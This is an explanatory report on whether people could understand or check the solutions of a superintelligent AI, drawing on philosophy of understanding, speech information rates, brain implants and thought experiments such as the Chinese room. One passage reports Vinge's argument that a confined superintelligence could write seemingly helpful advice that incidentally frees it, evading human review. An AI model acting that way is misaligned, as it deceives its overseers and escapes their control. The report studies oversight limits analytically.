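# Can humans understand or verify the solutions of a superintelligent AI that runs on separate hardware?

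## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a hypothetical intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. If engineers build one, it will probably run in data centres, separate from any human brain. People would give it a problem and later receive a solution, perhaps a drug, a reactor design or the proof of a theorem. Somebody would then have to decide what to do with it. Could that person understand why the solution is right, or at least verify that it is right without knowing why? Philosophers of knowledge, computer scientists and researchers who study the inner workings of AI systems have all worked on this problem, but they do not always answer the same question.

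"The machine's answer" can mean the solution, the process that produced it, or the explanation that comes with it. In the drug example, the solution is a molecule, the process is the computation that led the machine to it, and the explanation is a text, also produced by the machine, about why the molecule should work. That explanation may describe the process accurately, give a sound reason that played no part in the process, or be wrong. People can understand a solution while knowing very little about where it came from, so ignorance of a machine's process doesn't settle whether they can understand its solutions. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin through a stray mould, for example, and biochemists later worked out how it stops bacteria from building their cell walls.

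### Understanding, checking and trust

Understanding a solution means grasping why it works. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) contrasts this with plain knowledge. Someone can know that it is raining by looking, without any idea why it rains or when it will stop, but understanding something requires grasping how its parts depend on one another. Car mechanics who understand engines can make sense of an unfamiliar one and anticipate how changing one part will affect the others. The philosopher Alison Hills uses "cognitive control" for the ability to work with the connection between a fact and its explanation and draw new inferences from it. Someone who accepts the explanation on another person's word may have only a dim sense of that connection.

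We can therefore test whether a person understands a solution by asking what would happen if some part of it were different, and by checking whether they can apply the idea to a new case. Other philosophers, including Emily Sullivan and Kareem Khalifa, deny that such abilities distinguish understanding from ordinary knowledge, since knowledge takes abilities too. Their objection is about what is special about understanding, so the test is still usable.

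Some test of understanding is necessary because the feeling of understanding is unreliable. The psychologist Frank Keil found that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. The philosopher Henk de Regt holds that the feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. A fluent explanation from a machine could easily produce the feeling without the understanding.

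Checking means establishing that a result is correct, with or without understanding it. Trust means accepting a result that one has neither checked nor understood. Philosophers disagree about whether anyone can trust a machine. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust* quotes Karen Jones's view that people can rely on machinery but can trust only agents, "natural or artificial", because trusting someone means looking for goodwill in them. Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, describes another kind of trust, in which a person stops asking whether a thing will do its job. A climber can trust a rope in this way, and most people trust an online calendar in this way. In the New Statesman, Nguyen adds that to trust is to "lower the barrier of monitoring, challenging and checking". Nguyen's sense is the useful one for a machine's solutions because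 it applies whether or not the machine has a will.

A navigation app illustrates the difference between a solution, the process that produces it, and an explanation of it. A driver asks for the quickest way to a hospital, and the app sends her along a back road instead of the ring road. The route is the solution, the process is a search through a map of roads and estimated travel times, and the explanation is a message on the screen about an accident. She understands the route if she sees that the accident has blocked two lanes of the ring road, that the back road avoids the queue, and that the ring road would be quicker again once the accident was cleared. She can check in a minute that the route ends at the hospital by following it on a map. Checking that it is the quickest route is much harder, because she cannot drive both roads at once in the same traffic. If she follows the directions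 without understanding or checking them, she is trusting the app.

So whether a person can check a solution depends on which claim about it they want to check. A clear explanation is not a substitute for checking, because the story about the accident may be easy to follow but false.

### What a machine leaves for people to read

The most capable AI systems today are neural networks, programs that turn numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. The weights are the numbers that fix how strongly each unit in one layer affects the units in the next. A training procedure sets them, rather than an engineer, usually by starting from random weights and adjusting them over a vast number of examples until the outputs improve. The activations are the numbers the network computes as it turns a particular input into an output, so they change with every input while the weights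 stay the same. Whoever runs the machine can save both and have a complete record of the computation, but that record holds very little that a person can use, because it is an enormous quantity of unlabeled numbers.

A language model (a neural network that produces text) can also write out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Anyone who knows the language can read them, which is a great advantage over raw activations. But the network generates the chain of thought too, and nothing in how the network works guarantees that this text mentions everything that led to the answer.

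A formal proof is written in a language such as Lean, which is strict enough that a small program can check every step against fixed rules of logic. If the program accepts the proof and has no bugs, the theorem follows from the axioms, regardless of who or what wrote the proof and whether anyone finds it illuminating. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind, which takes serious work in some fields.

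### Superintelligence and the history of the question

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician I. J. Good (1965) defined such a machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good thought it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He assumed that people could use its instructions. He also thought that designers would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought. Engineers have since built very capable systems by training neural networks, without much of that understanding, which is one reason the question now comes up about existing machines.

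In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030. He disputed a proposal by the engineer Eric Drexler, who thought that people could confine such machines, examine their results and use them safely. In Vinge's thought experiment, you are locked in a house, with only limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly than you do. He argued that over some years of your own time you could surely devise "helpful advice" that would incidentally set you free. The masters may read every word of the advice, but they fail to notice what else it will bring about, so Vinge's reply is an argument about the limits of checking.

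Vinge called a mind that merely thinks faster "weak superhumanity" and used "strong superhumanity" for something more than speed. He doubted that running a dog's mind at high speed, even for a thousand years, would produce any human insight. Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998), including Vinge, argued on an email list about whether the comparison applies to people. One post, by Hal Finney, was titled "Are posthumans understandable?"

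The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject most of its present vocabulary. Bostrom (1997) defined a superintelligence as an intellect that far outdoes even the most gifted people in almost every field, and he counted scientific creativity, wisdom and social skill among those fields. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence* he distinguished several forms of it, which a reading-group guide to the book, *Superintelligence 5*, summarises:

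- A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only much faster. The guide gives the scale of the advantage that digital hardware might offer: components ten million times faster than neurons, with signals between them about two million times faster.
- A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. It does best on tasks that divide into parts, and it improves as members join or as their organisation gets better.
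- A quality superintelligence can carry out intellectual tasks that humans in practice cannot. It need not be faster or better at the things that humans already do.

Bostrom adds that each form could eventually bring about the others, so they could all accomplish the same things. This claim is about results, so it doesn't settle whether each form could understand the others' solutions. A fast but otherwise ordinary mind might build a quality superintelligence and collect its solutions, but it would then have to make sense of them like anyone else.

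Machines already outperform the best humans in particular fields. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players, in 2016. As of October 2026, no system is known to surpass people in practically every field, so general superintelligence remains hypothetical.

### The argument for a lasting gap

In this report, "the gap" is the difference between what a machine's solution depends on and how much of that a person can grasp. Everyone who has used software they could not have written has encountered such a gap. Below is the case that, with a superintelligence, part of it would be permanent.

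1. The reasoning happens on hardware that is not ours.
2. Only outputs of that reasoning, and records of it, reach us.
3. To understand a solution, a person must grasp the reasons for themselves; holding a record of them is not enough.
4. For some solutions no human could do this, whatever time, speed or information they had.

Therefore people will never understand some of a superintelligence's solutions. Many who accept this also conclude that people can neither verify nor safely rely on what they do not understand.

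A superintelligence would not have to run on separate hardware, so Premise 1 is not true by definition. Bostrom's definition doesn't specify what a superintelligence is made of, and he mentions cultured brain tissue as one possibility. Vinge's possible routes to superhuman intelligence included close links between computers and their users, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Separate hardware is the most likely case, given what companies are building.

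Premise 3 has good support, though philosophers contest it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Myles Burnyeat held that telling people things does not pass on understanding in the way it passes on knowledge. A traveller who hears that the train comes at 4:15 now knows it, but a teacher can explain type 2 diabetes flawlessly to students who still fail to see how it works. Linda Zagzebski thinks this is because each person can only grasp something first-hand. Hills thinks it is because understanding is an ability, and abilities are hard to pass on by talking.

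Critics answer with everyday cases. Stephen Grimm points out that if you ask why I am late and I reply "traffic", you seem to understand at once. Kenneth Boyd observes that nobody can do my believing for me either, and yet people gain knowledge by word of mouth all the time. These replies are fair, but they weaken premise 3 less than they might seem to. "Traffic" works because the listener already knows about roads and queues and only needs to learn what caused the delay. The critics themselves say that the listener must have the right conceptual scaffolding. Their replies show that a record can be enough for someone who is prepared to understand it, so the argument now depends on whether people could always become prepared.

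That is premise 4, and it is a very strong claim. It applies even to a human with unlimited time, so a proof of a billion easy steps would not be an example, even though no actual reader could finish it. Speed superintelligence alone also does little to support the premise, because a slower mind of the same kind could in principle retrace the steps. Supporting it would require something like quality superintelligence, and a reason to think that no human could acquire the missing quality.

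It also matters how much understanding premise 4 rules out. Duncan Pritchard, another philosopher of knowledge, describes someone who has learned from a reliable source that the moon's gravity causes the tides but would still ask how. Some philosophers would say this person already has a low degree of understanding. If premise 4 means only that no human would ever grasp every detail of certain solutions, it is easy to believe and not very alarming. The stronger claim, that no human could reach even that low degree of understanding, would be alarming and needs much more evidence. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption that a superintelligence would give people solutions of this kind even when a more intelligible one would work.

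The four premises do not imply that a solution people don't understand is unverifiable and unsafe to rely on, and the claim is false as a general rule. The driver can confirm that her route ends at the hospital without knowing how the app found it. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that a person can rationally believe something without having the evidence for it, and that depending on experts is often more rational than working everything out alone, which would lead to cruder and less reliable beliefs.

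But Hardwig was writing about human experts. A patient who cannot judge a surgeon can rely on other surgeons to do so, and on hospital records of how operations turned out. Records of outcomes might still help people check a superintelligence's solutions, at least when success or failure shows up soon enough to be useful. Review by other experts would no longer be possible unless those experts were also machines.

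## What physical separation adds, and whether joining brain and machine would remove it

The argument for a lasting gap in human understanding starts with the premises that a superintelligence would probably reason on machines outside our heads and that only its outputs and records would reach us. Both are likely true, but it is less clear what they add to the argument, because a person who can't follow a machine's solution might understand it no better if the machine were inside her head.

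### Why separation might matter

Two brains share no memory. The only path between them runs through one person's movements and the other person's senses, as Xie and Alanwar (2026) point out in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, a review of what language does to human thought. They compare a shared language to a codebook, a lookup table that every speaker has a copy of. The word "car" doesn't describe a car, so the listener needs an existing entry for it, filled in by years of seeing cars and riding in them.

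People's copies of a word's meaning differ more than they realise. Among 100 people, researchers found between 5 and 13 distinct meanings for common nouns such as "penguin", and speakers assumed everyone else shared their version. Still, the copies are similar enough for conversation. When someone tells a story, the listener's brain activity begins to follow the speaker's, and the match disappears when communication fails.

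A machine would lack much of what makes people's copies of the codebook similar. People have similar bodies and a common evolutionary history, and all of them learned as small children what it is like to be cold or to drop something, so they can talk about a heavy suitcase without first explaining these things. A network trained on text has learned how "heavy" relates to other words without ever lifting anything. More seriously, it may also use concepts for which no person has an entry. It could name such a concept, but the name would point to nothing in the listener's codebook.

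Language also seems to suit the limits on how much people can hold in mind at once. Futrell and Hahn (2025), in *Linguistic structure from a bottleneck on sequential information processing*, simulated codes that limit how much information the earlier part of a message carries about the later part. Such codes break messages into separate pieces that resemble words and phrases, and real languages also keep this information low. A machine that could hold far more in mind at once would not need to divide its thoughts this way. Putting its thoughts into words might then lose the connections between them that make a solution work.

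The part of this case that rests on bodies is weaker than it looks, because language can convey a good deal between two sides with different bodies if they share enough other concepts. People who are blind from birth learn from language what animals look like, and Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted people's judgments of shape, texture and size largely agree. The two groups differ most on colour.

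### How narrow the channel is

Engineers measure a channel's speed in bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (Coupé, Oh and colleagues, 2019) compared 17 languages and found that speech carries about 39 bits a second in all of them.

The researchers estimated how many bits each syllable carries, which depends on how hard it is to guess, and multiplied by the number of syllables per second. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, from the French national research organisation CNRS, gives a range from 5 bits per syllable, like a choice among 32 possibilities, to 8 bits, like a choice among 256. To reach 39 bits a second, a speaker needs nearly eight syllables a second at 5 bits each, or about five at 8 bits each. Speakers of languages with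 less information per syllable talk faster, so the languages convey information at roughly the same rate.

Bergey and DeDeo (2024), in *From "um" to "yeah"*, estimated that everyday English conversation carries only 13 bits of information a second. They used a language model to estimate how surprising each word was, given about the previous half-minute of talk. A word that is easy to predict from context carries little new information, even a fairly rare one like "protein" at the end of a sentence about the health benefits of fish. The estimate is too high if people predict their friends' words better than the model does, and too low if their attention wanders. It is compatible with the figure of 39 bits a second, which largely ignores the meaning of the preceding words.

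Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, estimate that human behaviour as a whole conveys about 10 bits of information a second. They counted only differences in action that matter to the task, so how hard a typist strikes the keys doesn't count, because it doesn't change the text. An expert typist produces 120 words a minute, or ten characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second.

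They made a similar estimate for perception with no typing involved. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors inspect a scrambled Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. The cube has about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arrangements, or roughly 2⁶⁵, so memorising one of them takes about 65 bits. A recent record holder spent 5.5 seconds looking:

65 bits ÷ 5.5 seconds ≈ 12 bits per second

By comparison, the colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second. The figure of 10 bits a second is a rough average. Zheng and Meister list rates from about 5 for memorising binary digits to 28–45 for reading and 30–50 for recognising objects.

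Critics dispute what the number covers. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight" but said that unconscious processes such as walking could show much higher rates, according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study estimating the human brain's information* (2025). Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, calculates that describing a person's posture takes about 465 bits a second, assuming that 14 groups of joints each have ten possible positions and change ten times a second. Paradromics has an interest in the answer, and the true figure is lower because joints move together, but the objection is still fair for movement.

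Other researchers doubt that there is one fixed rate. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, found that people process more information per second when a tracking task gets harder. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, estimated that the ability to select what to attend to has a capacity of 3 to 4 bits a second. Estimates for deliberate thought, which a person uses to follow an explanation, therefore range from a few bits to a few tens of bits a second.

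The best evidence that the channel matters is that nobody could take in a machine's complete record at such rates. Someone who absorbed 39 bits a second without sleeping would need about 1,300 years to get through a network with 100 billion 16-bit weights, not counting its activations.

But, as with penicillin, people seldom need the whole process, and what they do need can be short. James Watson and Francis Crick announced the structure of DNA in 1953 in a paper of little more than a page. Bits are also a poor measure of difficulty. A page of random letters carries more bits than a page of mathematics because no reader can guess the next letter, yet it contains nothing to understand. Bergey and DeDeo note that their measure leaves out the work of understanding the words. The channel limits how much a machine can send us in an hour, but we may be unable to understand even a short message.

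The channel is probably wider from machine to human, which is the direction that matters here. *Leverage Laws* (2026), a paper on how people work with AI agents, estimates that a person can tell a machine at most around 20 bits a second, the rate of speech, but argues that much more can pass the other way because a machine can answer with diagrams. If Zheng and Meister are right, people still take in only a small part of a diagram each second. But they can choose which part to look at, which they can't do when listening to a speech.

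### Other minds are separate too

Every other person's brain is also separate hardware. Your doctor reasons inside her head and you receive only what she says and writes, yet you may still understand why she chose one drug over another. If premises 1 and 2 were enough to produce a lasting gap, nobody would understand anybody. Defenders of the argument can fairly reply that people share the bodies and histories described above, but then the gap would come from how the AI differs from us rather than from its physical separation.

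People also do not always know their own reasoning, even though it happens in their own brains. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described a study in which shoppers judged the quality of four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. 40% chose the pair on the far right and only 12% the pair on the far left. When asked for their reasons, none of the shoppers mentioned position, and nearly all denied its influence when asked about it directly. Nisbett and Wilson also found that outsiders who only heard about such experiments tended to guess the same reasons that the participants gave. They concluded that people often explain their own behaviour as an observer would, using general theories about what causes what.

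This finding has limits. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that people can accurately report what they are attending to if they speak while they work, and that the worst errors come when they answer "why" questions afterwards. A mathematician who talks through a proof as she writes it may describe her thinking accurately. Still, the shoppers had the closest possible connection to the brain that made the choice, and they gave the wrong reasons for it.

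Machines are much easier to examine than brains in one respect, because anyone who holds a network's weights can copy the network, give the copy the same problem, change one number and see how the answer changes. No neuroscientist can do this with a person. Implants from the company Neuralink, for example, use about a thousand electrodes in a brain of roughly 86 billion neurons. Premise 2 is correct that only outputs and records reach us, but the obstacle is that people lack a way to explain from those records why the machine gave its answer. Interpretability research aims to provide one.

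Most users don't have the weights. A company that runs a superintelligence could keep them private and show the public only the answers. Its customers would then know far less than its engineers, but this would result from a commercial decision, which a law or contract could change.

Functionalism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, explains why location should matter so little. Functionalists hold that a mental state is defined by what causes it, how it interacts with other states and what behaviour it leads to. Pain, on this view, is whatever state injury tends to cause and that makes a creature want to avoid further injury. The same organisation could in principle exist in neurons or in silicon, in one room or spread across several. The best-known critic, John Searle, argued that real understanding depends on the biology of the brain. Even if he is right, his objection concerns a system's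 material and causal powers, which would not change if a superintelligence were moved closer to its user.

### A thermometer, a cut nerve bundle and a notebook

Philosophers and neuroscientists have described cases in which a person moves closer to or farther from a source of answers, or in which the boundary between the two is hard to locate. Comparing these cases can help show whether separation affects understanding.

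In *Theory of Knowledge* (1990), the philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined Mr Truetemp, a man whose surgeon has secretly given him an implant. It combines an accurate thermometer with a small computer that produces thoughts about the temperature. Truetemp thinks that it is 104 degrees. He is right, as he always is about temperature, but he doesn't know why he has these thoughts and has never checked them against a thermometer. Lehrer concludes that Truetemp doesn't know the temperature, because he cannot tell that the thought is correct.

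Some philosophers disagree. Reliabilists hold that a belief counts as knowledge if a sufficiently reliable process produced it, and Truetemp's chip is very reliable. *The Instability of Philosophical Intuitions* (Stacey Swain, Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg, 2008) found that people's willingness to say that Truetemp knows depended on which other example they had just read.

It is much clearer that Truetemp lacks understanding. He couldn't say how the reading would change if the sensor sat in direct sunlight, because he doesn't know that there is a sensor. The same problem would arise if the thermometer were replaced with a superintelligence that works on mathematics. Its owner might wake up certain that a famous conjecture is true, and be right. She would no longer need a screen or a sentence to get the answer from the machine, but she would have no more of the proof than if it had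 sent her a one-word message.

Joining her brain to the machine may even leave her worse off. She can doubt a message on a screen before believing it, but a conviction that arrives already formed gives her no natural occasion to check it. She could therefore end up simply trusting a solution she might otherwise have checked. Truetemp could gain a reason to rely on his chip by writing down his temperature thoughts for a month and comparing them with a thermometer. He would then be treating his own thoughts like the readings of an outside instrument.

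The second case comes from surgery. The two halves of the human brain communicate mainly through the corpus callosum, a bundle of about 200 million nerve fibres, which surgeons have sometimes cut to control severe epilepsy. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux tested a patient known as P.S. after this operation. They flashed a picture of a chicken's claw only to his left hemisphere, which controls speech in most people, and a snow scene only to his right. He then chose matching pictures from a set, pointing to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left.

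The shovel went with the snow. But when the experimenters asked P.S. about his choices, he said without hesitation that the claw went with the chicken and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. As far as anyone could tell, he wasn't lying. The half of his brain that gave this plausible explanation had no information about the snow.

Separation does matter here, because P.S. would have mentioned the snow if the fibres had been intact. A broad direct link can therefore carry information that is otherwise missing. But P.S. gave a false account even though the two halves of his brain had shared a body and an upbringing, and Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers invented reasons with their fibres intact. Evidently a person can learn through a direct link that there was a snow scene without learning why she chose as she did. Few split-brain patients exist, and researchers still argue over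 how divided their minds are. In *Split brain* (2017), Yair Pinto and colleagues tested two who could report that something had appeared anywhere in their field of view but could not compare items across its two halves.

The third case removes the boundary by argument. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art in New York, he looks up the address, on 53rd Street. Inga, who has a good memory, recalls it. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga, so he believed the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened the notebook, and his mind extends beyond his skin.

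If they are right, separate hardware can be part of a person's mind, and premise 1 needs rewording. But their conditions are strict. The notebook has to be a constant in Otto's life, he must be able to get at it easily, and he has to accept what it contains automatically. They are less sure about a fourth condition, that the information is there because Otto consciously endorsed it earlier. A superintelligence on a phone might meet the first three, but its new solutions would fail the fourth. Critics such as Frederick Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that a tool's close connection to a mind doesn't make it part of that mind.

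The outcome of that dispute makes little difference to understanding. Suppose Otto copies a proof he can't follow into his notebook. Clark and Chalmers could say that he now believes the theorem, and even that he remembers the proof. But if someone asked him what would happen if one assumption were dropped, he could only search the notebook for an answer already written there. The notebook adds to the information he has stored, but it doesn't give him the ability to work with it.

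### The proposal to merge

Some people hope to avoid the gap by joining brain and machine. Vinge described "intelligence amplification", better tools and closer links between people and computers, as an alternative to building an independent AI. He thought it was probably an easier way to reach superhuman intelligence, because in humans evolution has already solved the hardest problems. His proposals included chess tournaments open to human-computer teams, and he mentioned direct brain-computer links as an old dream of science fiction.

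Musk's company Neuralink makes such links, and he has described its purpose as a high-bandwidth interface that would let people live in symbiosis with AI. "You just can't communicate through your fingers," Zheng and Meister quote him as saying. "It's just too slow." After Neuralink's second human implant, he predicted that the company would beat existing speed records by orders of magnitude, according to Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second 'successful' human Neuralink implant*.

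Zheng and Meister call the belief behind this "the Musk illusion". A person could think any one of about a thousand thoughts in the next second, so they all seem present at once, but she can only have them one after another. Zheng and Meister predict that Musk would communicate with his computer at about 10 bits a second however many electrodes he used, and that a telephone would work as well. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, quoted in Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking*, agrees that perhaps "no amount of neural engineering" could get around the limit.

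Jiang (2026) is more cautious in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, noting that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies and so can't rule out faster thought underneath. Jiang still expects extra electrodes to bring diminishing returns. An implant may pick up a word that its user is preparing to say, or one that she considered and rejected. Only she can tell which she means, so her choosing and confirming become the slow step as the hardware improves.

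That applies to thoughts leaving the brain, but the hope of understanding a superintelligence depends on thoughts entering it. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* raises the most important objection to that hope, which is that brains have no common format for representing ideas. Programs can exchange files because programmers have agreed on formats, whereas each brain develops its own as it learns. The neural activity that accompanies a physicist's thought about entropy would mean nothing in a student's brain, where the neurons are connected differently and have taken on different roles.

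Bostrom adds that more bandwidth wouldn't help much, because healthy eyes already take in data quickly and the slow part is making sense of it. In their review, Xie and Alanwar estimate that the human retina outputs roughly 10 million bits a second. A student can see everything on a page of advanced mathematics and still learn nothing from it.

Bostrom's 2014 objection about formats is now somewhat weaker. Xie and Alanwar report that speakers of English, Chinese and French who heard the same story showed activity in one common conceptual space, and that large neural networks for images and for text increasingly represent the same things as similar. This suggests that engineers could one day translate between two brains, or between a brain and a machine, for ideas already represented in both. An idea represented only in the machine couldn't be translated this way, because the person's brain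 would have no corresponding pattern. The person would have to form that pattern by learning the idea.

### What implants can do so far

Brain–computer interfaces, devices that record from the brain or stimulate it, have made real progress. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes one that lets users type by attempting finger movements on an ordinary keyboard layout. Electrodes pick up the brain activity, and software turns it into letters with help from a language model. The faster of the two participants reached 22 words a minute with 1.6% of the words wrong. According to Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts*, that person had a spinal cord injury and could still speak, while the other had the nerve disease ALS and could not.

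Neuralink had implanted devices in 21 people by January 2026, according to Tesla Mag's *Neuralink* (2026). Some participants typed at up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026) gives the company's target for restored speech as 140 words a minute. In the best result so far, one participant in the speech trial reached 75 words a minute with 5.8% errors in his first week, according to the Russian technology site iXBT's *Neuralink подключила ИИ-агента Grok к нейроинтерфейсу для управления компьютером силой мысли* (2026). All of these figures come from Neuralink itself.

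Seventy-five words a minute is about 6 bits a second by the method Zheng and Meister used for the typist, which is less than a fast typist manages and about half the rate of a lecturer. In cursor tests, able-bodied people with a mouse average 8 to 10 bits a second, and Neuralink says several of its participants have matched this and one has slightly exceeded it. So the implants are returning people to roughly the normal human rate, which is a great benefit to someone who can't move or speak, but none of these results shows anyone going far beyond it. Paradromics advertises more than 200 bits a second for its device, but this is the rate at which the device collects information, and it doesn't show that a person can communicate that fast.

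All of these systems carry information out of the brain, and most of it comes from commands to muscles. Clubic's *Je parle avec mon esprit !* explains that the speech implant picks up signals on their way to the mouth, tongue and larynx and assembles them into sounds and then words. In March 2026 the process still took a few seconds.

By November 2026 Neuralink had linked a participant's implant to Grok, an AI agent, so that he could silently give it instructions to carry out on his computer. This is the nearest anyone has come to Musk's symbiosis, but Grok received the instructions as sentences, as it would from a keyboard. Chip.pl's *Neuralink połączył mózg człowieka ze sztuczną inteligencją. Pacjent zaczął nią sterować* (2026) adds that only one person had tried the prototype and that the company had published no detailed data on its accuracy.

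Devices that send information into the brain are older and work through the senses. Cochlear implants have given hearing to hundreds of thousands of people. Frank Holz and colleagues reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in 2025 that a wireless retinal chip had meaningfully improved the eyesight of 26 of the 32 people tested after a year. This result counts against Zheng and Meister's view, based on a 2020 review, that retinal implants have been unsuccessful. Neuralink's vision implant was still in development in March 2026. All these devices provide something to hear or see, which the user must interpret like any other sound or image.

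No interface has yet transmitted a concept. The closest experiments sent symbols with agreed meanings. In 2014 Carles Grau and colleagues recorded brain activity from a volunteer in India and used it to control magnetic pulses to the heads of volunteers in France, who saw flashes of light. A flash stood for 1 and no flash for 0, and the sequence encoded "hola" or "ciao". The words meant something only because people already knew them. Neuralink uses the name "telepathy" for a way to control devices, and The Debrief notes that it doesn't let patients read thoughts or send them to other people.

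Future devices may do more, but Jiang distinguishes skills from purely factual knowledge. A skill such as playing the piano involves the hands, the ears and years of corrected mistakes, so a pattern copied from one pianist's cortex wouldn't fit another person's body. Jiang leaves open whether a device could ever write factual knowledge into a brain. If it could, people might acquire a superintelligence's conclusions very quickly, but a person who received a conclusion without its connections to the rest of her knowledge would be in Truetemp's position.

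### How much of the gap separation explains

If engineers copied a human mathematician's mind onto a server, her reasoning would run on separate hardware and reach the world only through a screen, as premises 1 and 2 describe. Her colleagues would still understand her new proofs about as well as her old ones. But a person with a superintelligence in her skull, wired up like Truetemp's chip, would be unable to explain its solutions even though there was almost no distance between them.

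I take this to show that separation explains a fairly small part of the gap.

Physical separation accounts for the practical part of the gap between people and machines. A machine has to put its reasons into words or pictures and choose which ones to give, and the listener takes them in slowly. Better explanations and access to the weights can reduce this part, and an implant would add little for someone who can already see and hear. The rest of the gap comes from differences in what people and machines can do with an idea once they have it. If some solutions are permanently beyond people, the cause will be missing concepts or the amount of reasoning involved, so the argument depends almost entirely on premise 4.

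A much deeper merger might change this. The two halves of a brain cooperate so well because they grow up together, and an artificial part that developed alongside a child's brain might cooperate with it equally well. A person with such a part could perhaps answer the what-if questions and apply the machine's ideas to new cases, which would ordinarily count as understanding. Nobody knows how to build such a part. Even if somebody did, everyone without one would still have to learn about the solutions through that person's words, because her brain would be separate hardware from theirs.

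## Whether more speed, memory or information closes the gap

Premise 4 of the argument is that some solutions would stay out of reach however much time, speed or information people had. Ordinary experience seems to count against this. A student who can't follow a proof in an hour can often follow it in a week, and a person with a notebook can manage a calculation she couldn't do in her head.

### Thinking faster

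Vinge used "weak superhumanity" for a human-like mind that merely runs faster, and "strong superhumanity" for one that surpasses us in more than speed. He thought that most speculation about superintelligence described the weak kind, but that the strong kind was the better guide to the future, although he found it hard to say what it would be like. He also allowed that the sped-up dog mind in his example might do better if someone cleverly rewired it first.

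The dog example is persuasive because we know of abilities that dogs lack, such as language, and that more speed wouldn't give them. Nobody can point to a comparable ability that humans lack. So the example shows that a mind can have limits that speed won't remove, but not whether the human mind has any.

In October 1997 Bostrom asked the Extropians, an email list for enthusiasts of future technology, whether running a human brain fast enough would make it a superintelligence. Finney (1997) replied that he had argued the year before that it would not. He believed an average person would never come up with general relativity or quantum mechanics, no matter how long or hard they thought. He had also proposed testing this by giving an average person unlimited time on hard problems from Mensa, the society for people with high IQs. He reported no results, so his view is a conjecture.

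Even if Finney was right, his test measures whether people can find a solution, and someone who receives one from a superintelligence doesn't have to find it. Thousands of physics students learn general relativity every year, though hardly any would have invented it. So if people can't discover something at any speed, that is poor evidence that they can't understand it.

### Carrying out the steps by hand

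Bostrom (1997), in *Genius dogs*, pointed out that any person of normal intelligence could act as a universal Turing machine, given enough scrap paper, time and patience. A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape by following simple rules, and a universal Turing machine can imitate any other if it has the right instructions. If everything a superintelligence does is computable, as Bostrom assumed, a person who was fast enough and had the right program could do all of it.

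He thought that even dogs could do this. His example starts with twenty poodles trained to respond to coloured lights by pushing with a paw, which is enough to perform the basic operations of a Turing machine. Engineers copy the dogs' brains onto a vast computer, where the simulated dogs run back and forth along a virtual tape that carries the instructions. Bored dogs make mistakes, so the output is whatever most of them choose, and together they could run the program of a human genius.

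Finney objected that this assumes someone already has the superintelligent program, and that writing it is the interesting problem. He also said that the superintelligence would be a separate entity, and that the dogs would merely be running it. Yudkowsky (1997) agreed. He wrote that the intelligence is in the program, whether a human, a dog or a computer carries out the operations, and he accused Bostrom of making much the same mistake as Searle.

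He was referring to the Chinese room, a thought experiment that Searle published in 1980. Van Emden and Vellino reprint the original wording in *From Chinese Room to Human Window*. Searle, who can't read Chinese, imagines that he is locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which Chinese symbols to hand back in response to others, and he recognises all of them only by their shapes. He gets so good at this that people outside can't tell his answers from a native speaker's, yet he still doesn't know a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for understanding.

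The best-known response, called the systems reply, is that the understanding belongs to the whole system of man, rules and paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and still understand nothing. Philosophers still argue about the room, but both sides agree that the man himself doesn't understand, which is why defenders of the systems reply attribute the understanding to the whole system.

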